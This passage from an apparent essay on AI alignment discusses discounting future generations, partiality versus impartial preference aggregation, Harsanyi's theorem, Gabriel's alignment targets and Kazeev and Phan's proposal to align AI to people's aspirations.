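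A designer who doesn't know the right discount rate has a reason to give the far future more weight than the average rate implies. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the average weight after 200 years is 0.068, about 25 times the weight at a steady 3%. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that 1% is right. Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998 about uncertain interest rates. Applying it to uncertainty about ethics is more controversial, because people disagree about whether one can average over moral views.

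The remaining defence of discounting is that people are entitled to make their own choices. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes an argument that democratic governments should follow their citizens' preferences, and so should discount the future as citizens do in private decisions. A rival argument is that public investments should earn as much as private ones. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $13,150 in a century. Spending the $100 on a project that gives people $5,000 a century from now would therefore leave them worse off than investing it, even if their wellbeing were not discounted. This holds only if someone actually invests the money and passes it on. Robinson notes that the two arguments lead to the same discount rate only under special conditions.

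The democratic argument is fairly convincing when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. If a woman of 70 wants to spend her savings on travel, an assistant that saved the money for her eighties against her wishes would be overbearing. The argument is much less convincing for the waste store, because people living in 200 years have no vote now. Citizens' private decisions also don't show how they would weigh those people's interests, since someone can spend freely on herself and still vote for a store that will never leak.

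### Serving one person or everyone

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a robot that served only its owner's interests would harm strangers whenever doing so helped her. Laws would only partly prevent this, because a capable machine could find loopholes. At the other extreme, a robot that gave everyone's interests equal weight might leave its owner to make her own dinner after a hard day because people in Somalia needed its help more, so few people would buy one.

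There is a good case for an AI sharing its user's partiality to some extent. Most people don't regard their love for their own children as a mistake, and a friend would give those children more weight than strangers. If each person had an assistant, the assistants could also work somewhat like lawyers for each side in a dispute, with fair rules to balance their claims. But this arrangement leaves out people who can't afford a good assistant, as well as animals and future generations, who can't have one at all.

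Alternatively, one system could balance everyone's preferences directly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under this theorem, the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities if the people and the AI all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and if the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of being any of these people would choose equal weights.

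An AI that adds up people's preferences with equal weights can cancel out their self-regard. Suppose Ann and Ben each value an outcome at their own gain plus 0.5 times the other's gain. The sum is 1.5 × (Ann's gain + Ben's gain), so the AI is impartial between them although neither of them is. But if Ann values Ben's gain as much as her own and Ben values only his own, the sum is Ann's gain + 2 × Ben's gain. Because Ann is more generous, the AI gives Ben's gain twice as much weight as hers. Since people differ greatly in generosity, such an AI would favour selfish people.

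To prevent this, the AI could add up only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences, which cover a person's own welfare and leave out concern for others. Ann and Ben would then count equally. But the algorithm would first have to separate each person's concern for others from the rest of her preferences, and people's gifts reveal only a mixture of real concern, bias and social pressure.

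Ill will causes a similar problem. If Cal values an outcome at his own gain minus half of Dee's, and Dee cares only about herself, the sum of their valuations is Cal's gain plus half of Dee's, so his spite halves the weight her gain receives. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community but that the hostile part of his personality doesn't. This wouldn't exclude ordinary self-regard, because someone who cares less about strangers than about herself needn't wish them harm.

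The exclusion is hard to apply to real choices. An algorithm that discarded every apparent wish to make someone worse off would also discard the concern for fairness that may have led participants in Treiman and colleagues' study to reject low offers while training an AI.

The argument for impartiality is similar to Ramsey's objection to time preference. Pain is as bad for a stranger as for oneself, so it shouldn't matter who feels it, just as it shouldn't matter when. Some philosophers also distrust self-regard because of evolutionary debunking arguments. Defenders of partiality can accept that everyone's pain is equally bad, but they hold that a mother has special reasons to help her child because of their relationship. An AI acting for her doesn't have that relationship, so any reason it has to favour the child must come from its role. Whether people expect partiality depends on the role,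 since they expect a lawyer to favour her client but a judge to be impartial.

### Whether people take steps against a regularity

A designer might hope to avoid these arguments by counting a regularity as a bias if people, on reflection, take steps against it. Many people take steps against their impatience, such as putting savings where they can't easily reach them or taking a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop. Very few take similar steps to stop themselves from favoring their own children over strangers. The test therefore seems to imply that an AI should correct people's impatience and keep their partiality.

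Hume's chapter contains evidence against this division. He observes that strong passions make people partial in their own favour, and that government corrects this "in the same manner" as it corrects their preference for the near. Magistrates with no stake in a dispute decide it more fairly than either side would. People also accept rules that stop officials from hiring relatives and examiners from marking their own children's work. Because people take steps against partiality in judges and examiners but not in parents, the test can't classify self-regard as a whole.

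People may also support such rules for selfish reasons. Hume describes neighbours who want to drain a shared meadow. Two neighbours can easily agree to do it, but among a thousand, each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. If draining the whole meadow is worth $30 to each of a thousand owners and costs each of them $10, an owner who doesn't pay saves $10 and loses only about 3 cents from the undrained part. Yet even a completely selfish owner would vote to make everyone pay, because he would gain $20. He would be voting to restrain self-regard without thinking his own is wrong.

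The test is more reliable for impatience, but it misses the people who most need help. A sophisticated discounter foresees that she will be tempted to spend and locks her savings away. A naive discounter with the same discount curve expects to save next month and sees no need to do so. Under the test, impatience would count as a bias in the first woman and a value in the second. The designer could ask what the naive woman would do if she foresaw the temptation, but then the test would no longer depend on steps people actually take.

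Taking steps against a desire doesn't prove that the desire is a mistake. A person with an eating disorder may go to great lengths to resist hunger, and someone who locked her money away in January may need it for an operation in June. An assistant that lets her undo the restriction whenever she asks can't help her resist temptation, but one that refuses puts her January preference above her current one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that weighing the preferences of someone's past, present and future selves raises hard questions and treats one person as a collection of separate moments.

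The biggest gap concerns future people, who can't object. A woman who spends too much this year may regret it next year, but if her generation leaves a leaking waste store, other people suffer after she has died. Over two centuries, discounting becomes a kind of self-regard, and nobody alive today has a selfish reason to counter it. Parfit considered whether partiality could justify this, since people may care more about their children than about their grandchildren. He replied that people owe something even to strangers and should give their own descendants at least that much weight. So partiality could justify some discounting, but not a weight that keeps shrinking towards zero.

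### Interests and roles instead of preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that preferences are the wrong target for an AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six targets: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and moral values.

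When a woman tells an assistant to empty her pension fund and buy her a sports car, its response depends on what it aims at. If it aims to follow her instructions, it buys the car. If it aims at her informed preferences, it considers what she would want if she understood the tax bill. If it aims at her interests, it considers what she will live on at 80. If it aims at values, it also has to consider whether she would be wronging someone, such as a husband who relies on the pension.

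Gabriel lists severe hyperbolic discounting among the reasons not to rely on revealed preferences, along with malice and the tendency of deprived people to expect too little. The designer can't correct for these faults using the data alone. Even a rational, informed person might want to harm herself or others. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests, such as health, security and friendship, and that serving these would protect users from imprudence and make harm to others less likely. But interests don't settle how to weigh one person's claims against another's, or whether people who don't exist yet have claims.

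Gabriel sees a weakness in relying on living people's concern for future generations. That concern is real but probably fades as the generations become more remote, so he thinks it better to start from the idea that future people matter in themselves. He favours moral principles as the target for AI because they can combine respect for a user's wishes with limits that protect everyone else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should have a narrower target, which is to follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good personal assistant would admit when it isn't sure what its user wants, leave hard choices to her, let her values develop without manipulating her, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. It would explain what emptying the pension fund would cost, and perhaps suggest waiting a week, but it wouldn't try to optimise her life.

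This resolves much of Russell's dilemma, since a personal assistant can favour its user within limits, while a system that allocates hospital beds favours nobody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that an AI designed to serve all of humanity impartially is politically infeasible, because every developer that could realistically build one would be acting against its own incentives, and the AI would concentrate enormous power. These are serious practical objections, but they don't show that impartiality would be wrong.

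Their approach offers less help with long-term discounting. When people can't agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own system if the effects on others are small. A leaking waste store would have large effects, and most of the people it would harm can't negotiate. A hypothetical agreement could include them, but somebody would still have to decide how much their claims count, which is what the discount rate was meant to express.

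### Who chooses the aspirations

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject aligning AI to an agreement between everyone affected, because the agreement could endorse bad values if enough participants held them. They would instead train AI to be competent at achieving the user's goals, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They describe present bias as a gap between what people choose in the moment and what they want on reflection, and argue that companies widen this gap by designing products to capture attention. An AI that learned from people's late-night scrolling would treat scrolling as something they value.

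Kazeev and Phan emphasize honesty and rule out lies even when they would help. This is a useful safeguard for any designer who treats impatience as a bias. An assistant that aimed only for good results might falsely tell the woman that the law forbade her to touch her pension, and she might well be better off believing it.

Some of their evidence that people hold harmful values is weak. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. This shows that people believe the practice is common, not that they want it. A more relevant finding is that in both Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

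The proposed limits also leave most of the dispute about self-regard and discounting open. Lawfulness would stop an AI from bribing an official to get its user's son a job, but not from spending all evening on his application and no time on a stranger's. Competence doesn't settle how patient the AI should be, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, and her goal may be to have money today. They also treat economic growth versus conservation as a legitimate trade-off on which an AI should present a range of reasonable views. That trade-off depends in large part on how much weight to give people living in 200 years.

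Someone therefore has to decide which of a person's wishes are aspirations and which are flaws. The woman with the pension may aspire to be prudent, or she may have spent her life wishing she were less cautious. Kazeev and Phan reply to a similar objection by saying that their limits track something outside popular opinion, because accuracy depends on the facts and competence on results. No such external standard exists for the right discount rate or the right weight on a stranger's gain. Kazeev and Phan also concede that relying on such standards is a choice that belongs to a tradition, and they would publish the limits with reasons so that affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge them. This would make the choice easier to contest, but developers would still make it first.

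Gabriel doesn't expect people to agree on a true moral theory, so he looks for fair ways to choose principles despite their disagreements. A fair vote could still produce a steep discount on future generations, because only living people would take part. But a designer can't avoid choosing principles by going back to preferences, because, as Kazeev and Phan point out, an AI that learns from aggregate preferences in practice learns from whichever raters its developer's budget covered.
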